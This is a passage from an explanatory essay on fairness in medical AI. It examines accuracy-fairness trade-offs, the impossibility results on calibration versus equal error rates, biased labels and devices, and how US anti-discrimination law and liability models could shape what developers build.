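| Asian | 0.891 | 0.890 | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| Black | 0.824 | 0.832 | 67.1% | 67.7% |
| White | 0.852 | 0.860 | 64.7% | 66.0% |

AUROC rose slightly for four of the five groups and stayed almost the same for Asian patients. Sensitivity fell a little for men and for Asian patients, the two groups that CGGM had served best. The loss for Asian patients comes from two or three people in the test set, so it could be chance, but the pattern looks like a mild version of the usual trade-off. On a second dataset, which paired an eye image with the doctor's notes, MultiFair's sensitivity was between 2.5 and 4.9 points higher than the strongest competitor's in every group. On chest X-rays, MultiFair raised AUROC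 from about 0.79 to 0.81 for both sexes.

MultiFair did not equalize error rates. At a single threshold for all patients, the equalized-odds gap between racial groups in the first dataset was about 14.5 points. A competing fairness method had a gap of 7 points but a lower AUROC for every group. For Black patients, its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.832 for MultiFair. Zubair and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves ranking but does not reliably reduce gaps at a fixed threshold. Their results are therefore good evidence that differences in accuracy between groups can shrink without much loss, but they do little to show that a hospital can satisfy equalized odds without losing accuracy.

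In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draft radiology reports while discarding information about age, race and sex from its internal representation of the X-ray. They compared it with LLaVA-Rad, a similar model without this step, on MIMIC-CXR and on PadChest, a collection whose reports were originally in Spanish. The scores below use GREEN, a 100-point scale based on clinically significant errors in a report, where higher is better. The gaps are between the best-served and worst-served groups.

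| | LLaVA-Rad | FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, all patients | 35.8 | 34.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, gap by race | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR, gap by age | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, gap by sex | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| PadChest, all patients | 39.8 | 40.0 |
| PadChest, gap by age | 31.5 | 30.5 |
| PadChest, gap by sex | 4.8 | 4.6 |

Bhosale and colleagues say their method reduces disparities while maintaining overall quality. On PadChest, quality was maintained, but the gaps barely changed. On MIMIC-CXR, the gaps by age and sex shrank, but overall quality fell by 1.5 points, so at least one group got worse reports. The racial gap grew on this measure, although it shrank from 6.2 to 3.5 on another that checks whether the report names the right findings in the right places.

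The same experiment shows why models shouldn't be judged by gaps alone. Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model, had a racial gap of only 1.9 points on MIMIC-CXR, much smaller than FairLLaVA's. But its overall score was 16.1, less than half of FairLLaVA's, so its gap was small because it wrote poor reports for everyone. A standard adversarial method scored even lower overall, at 9.4, and Bhosale and colleagues think it made the model forget clinical knowledge along with the demographic information.

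### Why both sets of results can be right

Whether an experiment finds a loss depends partly on how good the original model was. Suppose a hospital's model has an AUROC of 0.80 for group A and 0.70 for group B, and the best achievable values with the same records are 0.86 for A and 0.78 for B. A researcher applies a fairness method and gets the third model in this invented table.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
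|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's original model | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Best model from the same records | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Model with the fairness method | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

The fairness method produced a smaller gap between the groups than either the original model or the best model. Both groups fared better with it than with the original model but worse than with the best model. A model that performs below the limit set by its data can improve for every group, and the gap may shrink as it does. Once it reaches that limit for every group, the only way to narrow the gap is to lower performance for the better-served group.

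This explains much of the disagreement. Pfohl and colleagues began with the best of 50 configurations, which probably left little room for improvement, so a penalty could only lower performance. MultiFair addresses a problem where ordinary training was known to waste information. When its parts were tested separately on the glaucoma scans, the fairness steps alone gave an AUROC of about 0.77 for both men and women, far below the full method's 0.88 and 0.84. The steps that balance the kinds of data, used alone, gave a much higher overall AUROC, but men were ahead by six or seven points. The combination did best overall. So most of the improvement came from making better use of the scans, and the fairness steps helped to share it more evenly between the sexes.

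The gain for Black patients in the readmission model may have a similar explanation. The ordinary network had few Black patients to learn from, so it may have been much less accurate for them than it could have been, and the penalty may have made its predictions more stable. This is a guess, since Pfohl and colleagues did not test the cause.

Nobody can observe the limit directly. In MEDFAIR, ten other algorithms failed to beat ordinary training, so ordinary training is probably close to the limit for those images, though a better network might still be much more accurate. The limit also applies only to a particular set of data. Hoche and colleagues raised it for neurological patients by correcting the label, and new measurements or more patients from the badly served group can also raise it.

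For a hospital, the useful comparison is therefore between a fairness method and the best ordinary model it could build or buy for the same task. A vendor can make almost any fairness method appear to lose no accuracy by comparing it with a weak model, and a critic can exaggerate the loss by setting the fairness penalty far higher than any developer would.

### What benchmarks cannot show

None of these experiments measured what happened to patients. All 35 studies in Gadhoumi and colleagues' review used old records. The reviewers follow a framework from Duke University's health system in which a hospital first runs a new model on current patients without showing clinicians the results, then tries it with a small group of users, and only then introduces it widely. None of the 35 methods had reached the first of these stages. The newer experiments by Yata, Narla, Zubair and Bhosale and their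 colleagues also relied on existing datasets.

Without such tests, it is hard to tell how much harm a loss of accuracy causes. Suppose a penalty lowers the AUROC of a readmission model by 0.03. If the hospital uses the score only to decide who gets a reminder call, and the calls don't prevent readmissions, the loss harms nobody. If a nurse visits the patients with the highest scores and the visits do prevent readmissions, some patients will be readmitted because the less accurate model ranked them too low to get a visit. Pfohl and colleagues say of their own benchmark that measures of accuracy and fairness mean little until someone connects them to the treatment that a prediction leads to.

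AUROC, the most common measure, can also be misleading because it doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. In the statin experiment, AUROC hardly changed, but the risk at which patients would qualify for treatment changed a lot. Zhang and colleagues reported sensitivity and specificity, but at thresholds chosen only for illustration, because the right threshold depends on how a hospital would use the model. They also had a radiologist check some of the labels, which turned out to be unreliable.

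Several of the experiments share data sources, so their results are not fully independent. The studies led by Zhang, Zong, Zubair and Bhosale all used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert or both. MIMIC-CXR comes from a single hospital in Boston, which also supplied the intensive care records in Pfohl and colleagues' study. If these datasets have unusual errors or an unusual mix of patients, the same flaw will affect several experiments, and their agreement will be weaker evidence about other hospitals.

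## What a gap in error rates shows about a model

In most of these experiments, a smaller gap in error rates between groups counted as progress. That is reasonable when the gap is evidence of a fault in the model, as it often is. But a model can have a large gap while treating patients at equal risk alike, and it can be seriously wrong about one group with no measured gap.

### A calibrated model with unequal error rates

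Suppose a model gives each patient a risk of either 80% or 20%, and the hospital flags those at 80%. Both figures are correct in groups A and B. The groups differ only in their mix, because half of A's patients are high-risk, compared with a fifth of B's. With 1,000 patients in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients (all flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| of whom sick | 400 | 160 |
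| Low-risk patients (none flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| of whom sick | 100 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% |

The model misses half of the sick patients in B and a fifth of those in A. Under equal opportunity, this would count as unfair to B. Yet in both groups, a patient at 80% risk gets an alert and a patient at 20% risk does not. B's sensitivity is lower because it has so many low-risk patients that they account for half of its sick patients, even though few of them are sick.

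Other measures of the same model give different results. It classifies 80% of patients correctly in both groups, so a minimax rule based on overall error would give no reason to change it. However, its AUROC is 0.80 in group A and 0.72 in group B.

To raise B's sensitivity to 80%, the hospital would have to flag 480 of B's low-risk patients. It would find 96 more sick patients, but B's false positive rate would rise from 5.9% to 62%. The hospital could instead lower A's sensitivity by no longer flagging about 188 of A's high-risk patients, of whom 150 are sick. If the right decision threshold is between 20% and 80%, either change would make decisions worse for the patients it affects.

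Error rates also depend on who else is in the group. Suppose the hospital starts using the model on 500 more patients from group A, all of them low-risk. The model flags none of them, and nobody else's care changes, but group A's sensitivity falls from 80% to 67% and its false positive rate from 20% to 11%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the same effect in decisions about whom to detain before trial. It also points out that less accurate predictions can lower a group's false positive rate, so a fall in that rate doesn't prove that a model has improved.

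### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that shows how general this pattern is. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are sick, which is 80% in both groups here. With *p* for prevalence,

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

The formula only counts patients. The share of all patients who are both sick and flagged is *p* × sensitivity. With a PPV of 80%, every four correct alerts come with one false alarm, which is the ratio (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the false alarms by the healthy share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. For the two groups:

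A: 0.50/0.50 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.80 = 20%

B: 0.32/0.68 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.50 = 5.9%

If both groups have the same PPV but different prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate cannot both be equal. Even if B's sensitivity were 80%, its false positive rate would be 9.4%, less than half of A's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They asked when a model can be calibrated in each group and also give sick patients the same average score in both groups, and healthy patients the same average score in both. Call these averages *s* and *h*. In a calibrated group, the average score of all patients equals the prevalence, so

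*p* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

which rearranges to *p* / (1 − *p*) = *h* / (1 − *s*). If *s* and *h* are the same in both groups, the prevalence must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect model, where *s* is 1 and *h* is 0. In the example, sick patients have an average score of 68% in A and 50% in B. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that aiming for approximate equality doesn't avoid the problem, because the groups would still need almost the same prevalence or the model would have to be almost perfect.

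Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica had found that 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had been labelled high-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Some gap in these error rates was unavoidable because the scores were calibrated and the rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

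In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) concludes that false positive rates give no information about fairness. He thinks a procedure is fair if its decision threshold gives proper weight to the interests of everyone a mistake might harm, and that this requires calibrated scores but not equal error rates. In his example, a programme gives money to high-risk defendants instead of jailing them. Equalizing false positive rates there would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

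Long seems right about groups A and B, but his conclusion is too sweeping for medicine, where unequal error rates can matter even when nobody has set an unfair threshold. Chouldechova shows that when a high score brings a penalty, innocent people are penalized more often in the group with the higher false positive rate. If the hospital's treatment were risky, 20 of every 100 healthy patients in A would face that risk needlessly, compared with six in B. Changing A's threshold would be the wrong response, but the burden on A's healthy patients is a good reason to look for a better test.

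The theorems also don't account for every gap. In the invented ward, deterioration was equally common in both groups, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the gap in sensitivity. That gap came from the protected patients' sparse records, which the hospital could improve.

### When the best possible model has equal error rates

Groups can differ in more ways than prevalence. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out when the best possible model would have equal error rates across groups. This model gives each patient the true share of people with the same recorded features who have the condition. They separated cases where the features cause the condition, as smoking causes lung cancer, from cases where the condition causes the features, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray.

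| How the groups differ | Equal error rates if the model ignores group? | Equal error rates if the model uses group? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: one group has more risk factors, but the same features mean the same risk | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome shift: features are alike, but an unrecorded factor raises one group's risk | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift: the condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Yes | Not guaranteed |
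| Presentation shift: the condition is equally common but looks different | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Combinations of these | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Groups A and B are a case of covariate shift. The best model that uses group is calibrated for every group in all of these settings. For the best model that ignores group, this is guaranteed only under covariate shift.

The one "yes" in the table disappears when the model uses the patient's group, and their simulation of label shift helps to explain why. Half of one group has the condition, and a tenth of the other. A single measurement averages 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1, whatever their group. With a 50% threshold, the best possible models would perform like this:

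| | Group with 50% prevalence | Group with 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring group: sensitivity | 72% | 72% |
| Ignoring group: false positive rate | 8% | 8% |
| Ignoring group: patients misclassified | 18.0% | 9.8% |
| Using group: sensitivity | 84% | 46% |
| Using group: false positive rate | 16% | 2% |
| Using group: patients misclassified | 15.9% | 7.0% |

Sick patients have the same range of measurements in both groups, so a model that ignores group flags the same share of them. A model that uses group raises the scores where the condition is common and lowers them where it is rare. It makes fewer mistakes in both groups and has a gap in sensitivity of 38 points. An auditor who checked only for equalized odds would choose the model that is wrong more often for everyone. (A 50% threshold is unusual in medicine, but a gap would appear at other thresholds too.)

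### Comparing similar patients

Since a raw gap could come from the mix of patients or from a bad model, Pfohl and colleagues recommend a second comparison. An analyst reweights the whole population to resemble one group, then compares the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in that group. Groups A and B together have 700 high-risk and 1,300 low-risk patients. To match B's mix of risks, the analyst gives each high-risk patient a weight of 200/700 and each low-risk patient a weight of 800/1,300, the shares of each kind who belong to B. The model's sensitivity is 50% in both the weighted population and B, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap.

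The analyst has to decide what to match on. Matching on the recorded features works under covariate shift, and matching on the outcome works under label shift if the model doesn't use group membership. Matching on the score works in every setting if the model is the best possible one for each group.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on California census records and reported results separately for each racial and ethnic group. One model, using records of about 950,000 people, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Another, using about 730,000, predicted whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. For income, the recorded features explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved it only slightly. For insurance, the features generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity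 improved predictions for nearly every group. So people with the same recorded features had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group, which would give a developer reason to look for a missing feature.

A matched comparison can also hide a model's flaws. Suppose developers trained a model on few smokers, and it predicts equally badly for smokers in both groups. Matching on smoking then removes the gap, although the group with more smokers still gets worse predictions. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using matched comparisons alongside unmatched ones.

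Very large gaps are worth investigating in any case. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested a model that detects an enlarged heart. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across groups found by an algorithm, and from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded patient information. The paper argues that prevalence alone can't explain the range, because sensitivity and AUROC don't depend on prevalence. That doesn't follow, since both measures differ between A and B only because of the mix of risks, which also determines prevalence. But a model that finds one in ten sick patients in some group is failing those patients, and a matched comparison would help show why.

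### When the records are wrong

All of these tests depend on records that are accurate and include the right people. Pfohl and colleagues simulated data that included 80% of the healthy patients in each group, but 50% of the sick patients in one group and 25% in the other. This could happen if sick people in the second group rarely reached the hospital. A model that used group membership could be perfectly calibrated in these data, and no test on the same data could reveal that, among patients with a score of 20%, the true risk was about 29% in the first group and 44% in the second.

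The outcome that developers choose to predict can do as much damage. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. They had its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more, and did not use race.

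The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was well calibrated for predicting costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for a care-management programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care and lower trust in doctors may be among the reasons. When they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

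They then trained three new models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs among those patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
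| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The third model predicted costs less accurately than the others but was the best at finding sick people. This weakens the argument from benefit, which begins with the doctor's duty to give each patient the best available judgment about their condition. A forecast of a patient's bills is not a judgment about their condition, however accurate it is, so a hospital that rejected the third model to preserve accuracy would be preserving the wrong kind of accuracy. The case is also a problem for people who judge models by calibration, since the original algorithm was calibrated for costs but not for health.

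The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers kept the rest of the training process the same and did not use a parity constraint.

Measuring devices can cause similar problems. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen with a sensor on the skin, tend to read too high in patients with darker skin. In a study of 26,603 intensive care patients, cited in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports rates of 9.6% and 5.8%. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in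 Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review, found too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about how much harm follows, although patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently had worse outcomes than others.

A prediction model that uses pulse oximeter readings will treat the same number as the same risk. According to *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, readings of 92% to 95% hid low oxygen in 7.6% of Black patients and 4.7% of white patients. Developers could correct for readings that were consistently too high by a known amount. But *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans, found that readings for Black patients were also less precise. Software can't restore information that the device failed to record, but better sensors would capture it.

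If developers define the outcome with the same device, the measured error rates may not show the gap. Suppose 100 patients in each group have dangerously low oxygen, and the oximeter detects 95 of the white patients and 85 of the Black patients. A model that predicts the oximeter's readings perfectly would have a measured sensitivity of 100% in both groups, but its true sensitivity would be 95% for white patients and 85% for Black patients.

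Bad labels can also exaggerate a gap. Zhang and colleagues found in their chest X-ray benchmark that every model did much worse for older patients. The labels came from software that scans radiologists' written reports. A radiologist on the team reread 1,200 reports that the software had labelled "No Finding", meaning that nothing was abnormal, and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Label quality differed significantly by age, but not by sex or ethnicity. It was worst for patients over 80 and best for those aged 18 to 40, so part of the age gap may come from the labels. The radiologist didn't look at the X-rays or check any reports that the software had labelled abnormal, so this review couldn't catch errors in the reports themselves or in the abnormal labels.

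Like X-ray reports, triage records can contain false labels. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of the triage labels in a German emergency department's records were false. The model's results for children and elderly patients differed most from its overall results, and the paper reports that staff are known to overestimate the urgency of children's cases.

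### Matching the remedy to the cause

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, separate a group's expected prediction error into

squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the distance between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one, and variance is how much the predictions would change if the model were trained on a different sample of patients. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same measurements. Recruiting more patients from a group can reduce bias and variance but not irreducible error.

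This helps to explain some puzzling results. In one chest X-ray study that Petersen and colleagues discuss, models trained only on women were less accurate for women than for men on some diseases, including collapsed lung. They suggest that the reason may be breast tissue, which obscures part of the image. In their own study of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, increasing the share of women in the training data slightly improved results for both sexes.

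The causes of a gap call for quite different remedies:

| Cause | Possible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The group's results keep improving as developers add more of its patients | Recruit more patients from the group, or use a simpler model |
| Worse measurements | Results level off, and the group's readings are noisier | A better device or an additional test |
| Intrinsic difficulty | Results level off even with good measurements | New kinds of measurement, or a different prediction task |
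| Biased labels | Patients with equal scores differ on other signs of illness, such as blood tests | Expert relabelling, or a different outcome |
| Different mix of risks | The gap vanishes when the analyst compares similar patients | No change to the model |

Whether a gap in error rates reflects poor measurement or intrinsic difficulty can depend on what hospitals record. Hormone levels affect many diagnoses more in women than in men, so a task may stop being harder for women once hospitals start recording those levels.

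Biased labels need attention first because the other checks rely on correct labels. They also complicate the advice to let a model use the patient's group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled a random quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. A model that could easily tell a patient's group from the image learned to underdiagnose the mislabelled group, while one that could not mostly learned the right pattern from the other group's correct labels. A small set of trustworthy labels may help, since *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that results for mammograms differed notably depending on whether researchers set the threshold with unbiased labels.

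Petersen and colleagues reject levelling down in medicine and think that, in theory, developers can often reach near-equal performance by improving results for the worse-served group. They cite skin disease models whose gaps between skin tones shrank greatly after further training on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They admit that better data may be hard to collect and that nobody has a reliable general method for finding the cause of a gap. They also give a hospital little guidance on what to do with its current model in the meantime.

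Their goal is equal overall accuracy, which groups A and B already have, but better measurements would also narrow the gap in sensitivity between them. If a new test sorted the same patients into risks of 95% and 5%, with the same number of sick people in each group, the model would find 95% of the sick patients in A and 89% in B, and false positive rates would fall to 5% and 2%.

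## What happens when equal performance becomes a legal duty

Hardt and colleagues hoped that a parity rule would push developers to improve their models for poorly served groups. Whether a legal duty would do this depends on what the law requires and how companies and doctors respond.

### What the law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule about clinical tools, 45 CFR 92.210. The official online text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), sets out three duties:

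- A hospital must not discriminate on any of the six grounds through its use of tools that support decisions about patient care.
- It must make "reasonable efforts" to identify uses of tools that take one of the six traits as an input.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The last two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. Hospitals have many tools to identify, because the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as neural networks, and many clinical models use age or sex. However, a hospital that looked only for tools using race would have missed the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which didn't use race.

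The rule doesn't mention error rates. According to *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, a difference in accuracy between groups is not necessarily unlawful, and it is unsettled how far the general ban covers such gaps when a tool doesn't use protected traits. When HHS proposed the rule, its listed concerns included prognostic scores that perform differently by race, even if race was not an input. HHS declined to make hospitals liable without fault. So a hospital using the invented ward's model, which finds 65% of emergencies in one group and 40% in the other, might have to explain what it did about the gap, but the rule doesn't clearly require the hospital to close it.

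Levelling down could itself be illegal. Every patient has a race, a sex and an age, so the ban on discrimination also covers patients in the unprotected group. A hospital that raised the alert threshold only for white patients could face a claim of disparate treatment, meaning deliberately treating people differently because of a protected trait. A hospital that replaced its model with a less accurate one for everyone would be harder to challenge, because it would not use race to decide who gets an alert.

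Federal enforcement now focuses less on unequal outcomes. Disparate-impact liability covers practices that treat everyone alike on paper but harm one group more. Executive Order 14281, from 2025, made it government policy to end this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its rules under Title VI, the 1964 law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS did the same in July 2026, though it will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had been the main route for such complaints since 2001, when the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

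HHS's reasoning resembles the objection to levelling down. It argued that liability for unequal effects encouraged hospitals to balance their results by race to avoid trouble, and the director of its civil rights office promised not to pressure them to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The announcement gives no example of a hospital that did this. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group that opposes the change, warns in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that discriminatory effects in health care will become harder to find and correct.

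The July change could also make it harder to help a badly served group. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), a trade association's summary, lists among the removed provisions one that had allowed hospitals to give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital might have used it to defend a lower alert threshold for Black patients. Section 1557 rules still permit "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome past barriers, but it isn't clear whether a race-based threshold would qualify.

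The rule on clinical tools was still in force in October 2026. A federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that dealt with gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest remained in force. LeadingAge notes that the July change applies only to Title VI. However, Section 1557 borrows its enforcement mechanisms from Title VI and three other laws, so complaints about racial gaps in a model's accuracy may now be harder to pursue.

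The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts more of the duty on developers. Developers of high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, must examine their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. This duty does not require equal error rates, and it did not yet apply to medical devices in 2026.

### How liability could change what companies build

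Three business-school researchers, Luan, Singh and Dai, examine how liability for unequal accuracy could affect both the company that builds an AI system and the doctor who uses it. Their results are mathematical, not based on observations of real doctors or companies.

In their model, each patient needs one of two treatments. The right one brings a benefit *b* and the wrong one brings nothing. After examining the patient, the doctor is somewhere between 50% sure of the right treatment, which is no better than guessing, and 100% sure. The doctor can also consult an AI that picks the right treatment with probability ρ. Each use costs the patient *c*, which could be a fee or the discomfort of having an algorithm involved, and earns the doctor a payment *r*. The weight that the doctor gives to personal gains and losses is θ. The doctor consults the AI if

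confidence < ρ − (*c* − θ*r*) / *b* − (1 − ρ) × θℓ / *b*

The last term is the expected cost of liability. The doctor pays ℓ after following a wrong recommendation, but only if the patient is in the disadvantaged group and the AI is less accurate for that group.

The company earns a fee each time a doctor uses the AI. Raising accuracy for a group to ρ costs the company κ(ρ − ½)², and κ is higher for the disadvantaged group because good data on its patients are scarcer.

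Suppose the right treatment is worth 100, each use of the AI costs the patient 16 and pays the doctor 14, and the doctor weighs money and the patient's health equally. The disadvantaged group is half the size of the advantaged group, and improving accuracy for it costs twice as much. With a suitable fee, the company does best with an accuracy of 90% for the advantaged group and 60% for the disadvantaged group. Without liability, the doctor uses the AI when less than 88% sure of the right treatment for an advantaged patient, or less than 58% sure for a disadvantaged one. If the doctor's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the doctor uses the AI for 76% of advantaged patients and 16% of disadvantaged patients.

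A liability cost of 10 adds an expected cost of 4 to following the AI for disadvantaged patients, because the AI is wrong about 40% of them. The doctor's cut-off then falls from 58% to 54%, and use of the AI in this group falls from 16% to 8%. A doctor who openly avoided AI because of a patient's race could face a claim of disparate treatment, so Luan and colleagues expect this reluctance to appear in ways that are hard to audit, such as how readily a doctor consults the tool when unsure.

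As liability grows, the company has more reason to improve accuracy for disadvantaged patients, because a more accurate AI exposes doctors to fewer claims. At first the extra liability outweighs the gain in accuracy, and doctors' use of the AI keeps falling. In the model, use starts to rise again with liability once accuracy for these patients reaches 75%. If liability is high enough, the company switches to equal accuracy, which in the model removes the liability altogether.

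Until that switch, liability has the effect that supporters of parity want, because the company improves the AI for disadvantaged patients and leaves accuracy for the others unchanged. However, use by disadvantaged patients falls and then rises only when the company's fee is in a middle range. With a lower fee, their use falls until the company switches designs or stops serving them. With a higher fee, the company responds so strongly that their use rises from the start.

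### What an equal-accuracy mandate does in the model

Luan and colleagues also consider a hypothetical law that requires equal accuracy, which goes further than the American rule. In their example, the company would respond by setting accuracy at 70% for both groups. The advantaged group would lose 20 percentage points and the disadvantaged group would gain 10. The loss is twice the gain because accuracy costs twice as much to improve for the disadvantaged group.

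| | Accuracy | Share of patients for whom the doctor uses the AI | Average gain per use | Average gain per patient in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, no mandate | 90% | 76% | +5 | +3.8 |
| Advantaged, mandate | 70% | 36% | −5 | −1.8 |
| Disadvantaged, no mandate | 60% | 16% | −10 | −1.6 |
| Disadvantaged, mandate | 70% | 36% | −5 | −1.8 |

Both groups end up worse off. The AI becomes more accurate for disadvantaged patients and each use does less harm, but the doctor uses it with them more than twice as often, so the total harm grows.

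This is weaker evidence against parity than it first seems, because the AI cost disadvantaged patients more than it benefited them even before the mandate. Even when the doctor had no idea which treatment was right, following an AI with 60% accuracy added only 10 to the patient's expected benefit and cost the patient 16. The doctor used it because of the payment. The equations imply that, in general, when liability is negligible, a mandate can make disadvantaged patients worse off only if the AI was not worth its cost to any of them beforehand.

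When liability is higher, a mandate can do harm in another way. The threat of liability may have been stopping the doctor from overusing the AI on disadvantaged patients, and equal accuracy removes that threat while the payment remains.

The payment per use is therefore the assumption that matters most. Luan and colleagues find that the mandate helps disadvantaged patients and harms advantaged ones if using AI hurts a doctor's reputation enough to outweigh the payment. The result also depends on the patient's cost, which is low for an alert system that runs in the background. In the equations, a mandate can't harm the disadvantaged group if both this cost and the payment are close to zero. The company's fee matters too. With a higher fee than in the example, the mandate would help disadvantaged patients and harm the others, and with a lower fee it could do the reverse.

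Several other assumptions are open to question:

- Liability arises only from a gap in accuracy and disappears when the gap does. Luan and colleagues say that this is their own modelling choice, since the American rule doesn't single out equal accuracy.
- The doctor bears the liability personally. In practice it might fall on the hospital, which could respond by choosing a different product.
- The doctor knows how accurate the AI is for each group. Many doctors don't, because companies often publish little about it.
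- The cost of improving accuracy stays fixed, so the model leaves out the possibility that a company collects better data once and finds later improvements cheaper. That long-run effect is a large part of the case for parity rules.

The last omission could also hide a harm. Luan and colleagues point out that if liability makes doctors use AI less for disadvantaged patients, those patients may be missing from the data companies use to retrain it, and its accuracy for them could fall further.

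A mandate could still harm both groups in two variations of the model, one where the company also set its own price and one where doctors began with different beliefs about the two groups. In the calculated cases, the level of liability that was best for patients overall was always just below or just above the point where the company switches to equal accuracy. Total patient welfare was therefore sometimes higher with unequal accuracy and sometimes with equal accuracy, so the model does not show in general which one a law should encourage.

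### Patients whom no protected category covers

Section 1557 covers six traits, but not poverty or rural residence, and researchers seldom check fairness by either. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 healthcare studies that assessed fairness between groups. Demographic traits such as sex, race and age appeared in 90% of the studies, and socioeconomic traits in only 19%. Five studies compared patients by income and six by type of insurance. The review lists no category for rural residence, although seven studies compared regions or nationalities. It searched one database for papers that used the phrase "bias mitigation", so it may have missed relevant work.

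The unprotected group includes people who are badly off in other ways, and levelling down may harm them most. Suppose that 200 of the invented ward's 800 unprotected patients are poor, and that their records are as thin as those of the protected patients. None of them scores 40%, and 40 of them score 20%. To reduce sensitivity for the unprotected group from 65% to 40%, the hospital drops the alerts with the lowest scores first. It stops flagging all 60 unprotected patients who score 20%, including the 40 who are poor, and 20 of the 100 who score 40%.

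| | Deteriorating patients | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Unprotected, poor | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Unprotected, better off | 60 | 44 | 32 |

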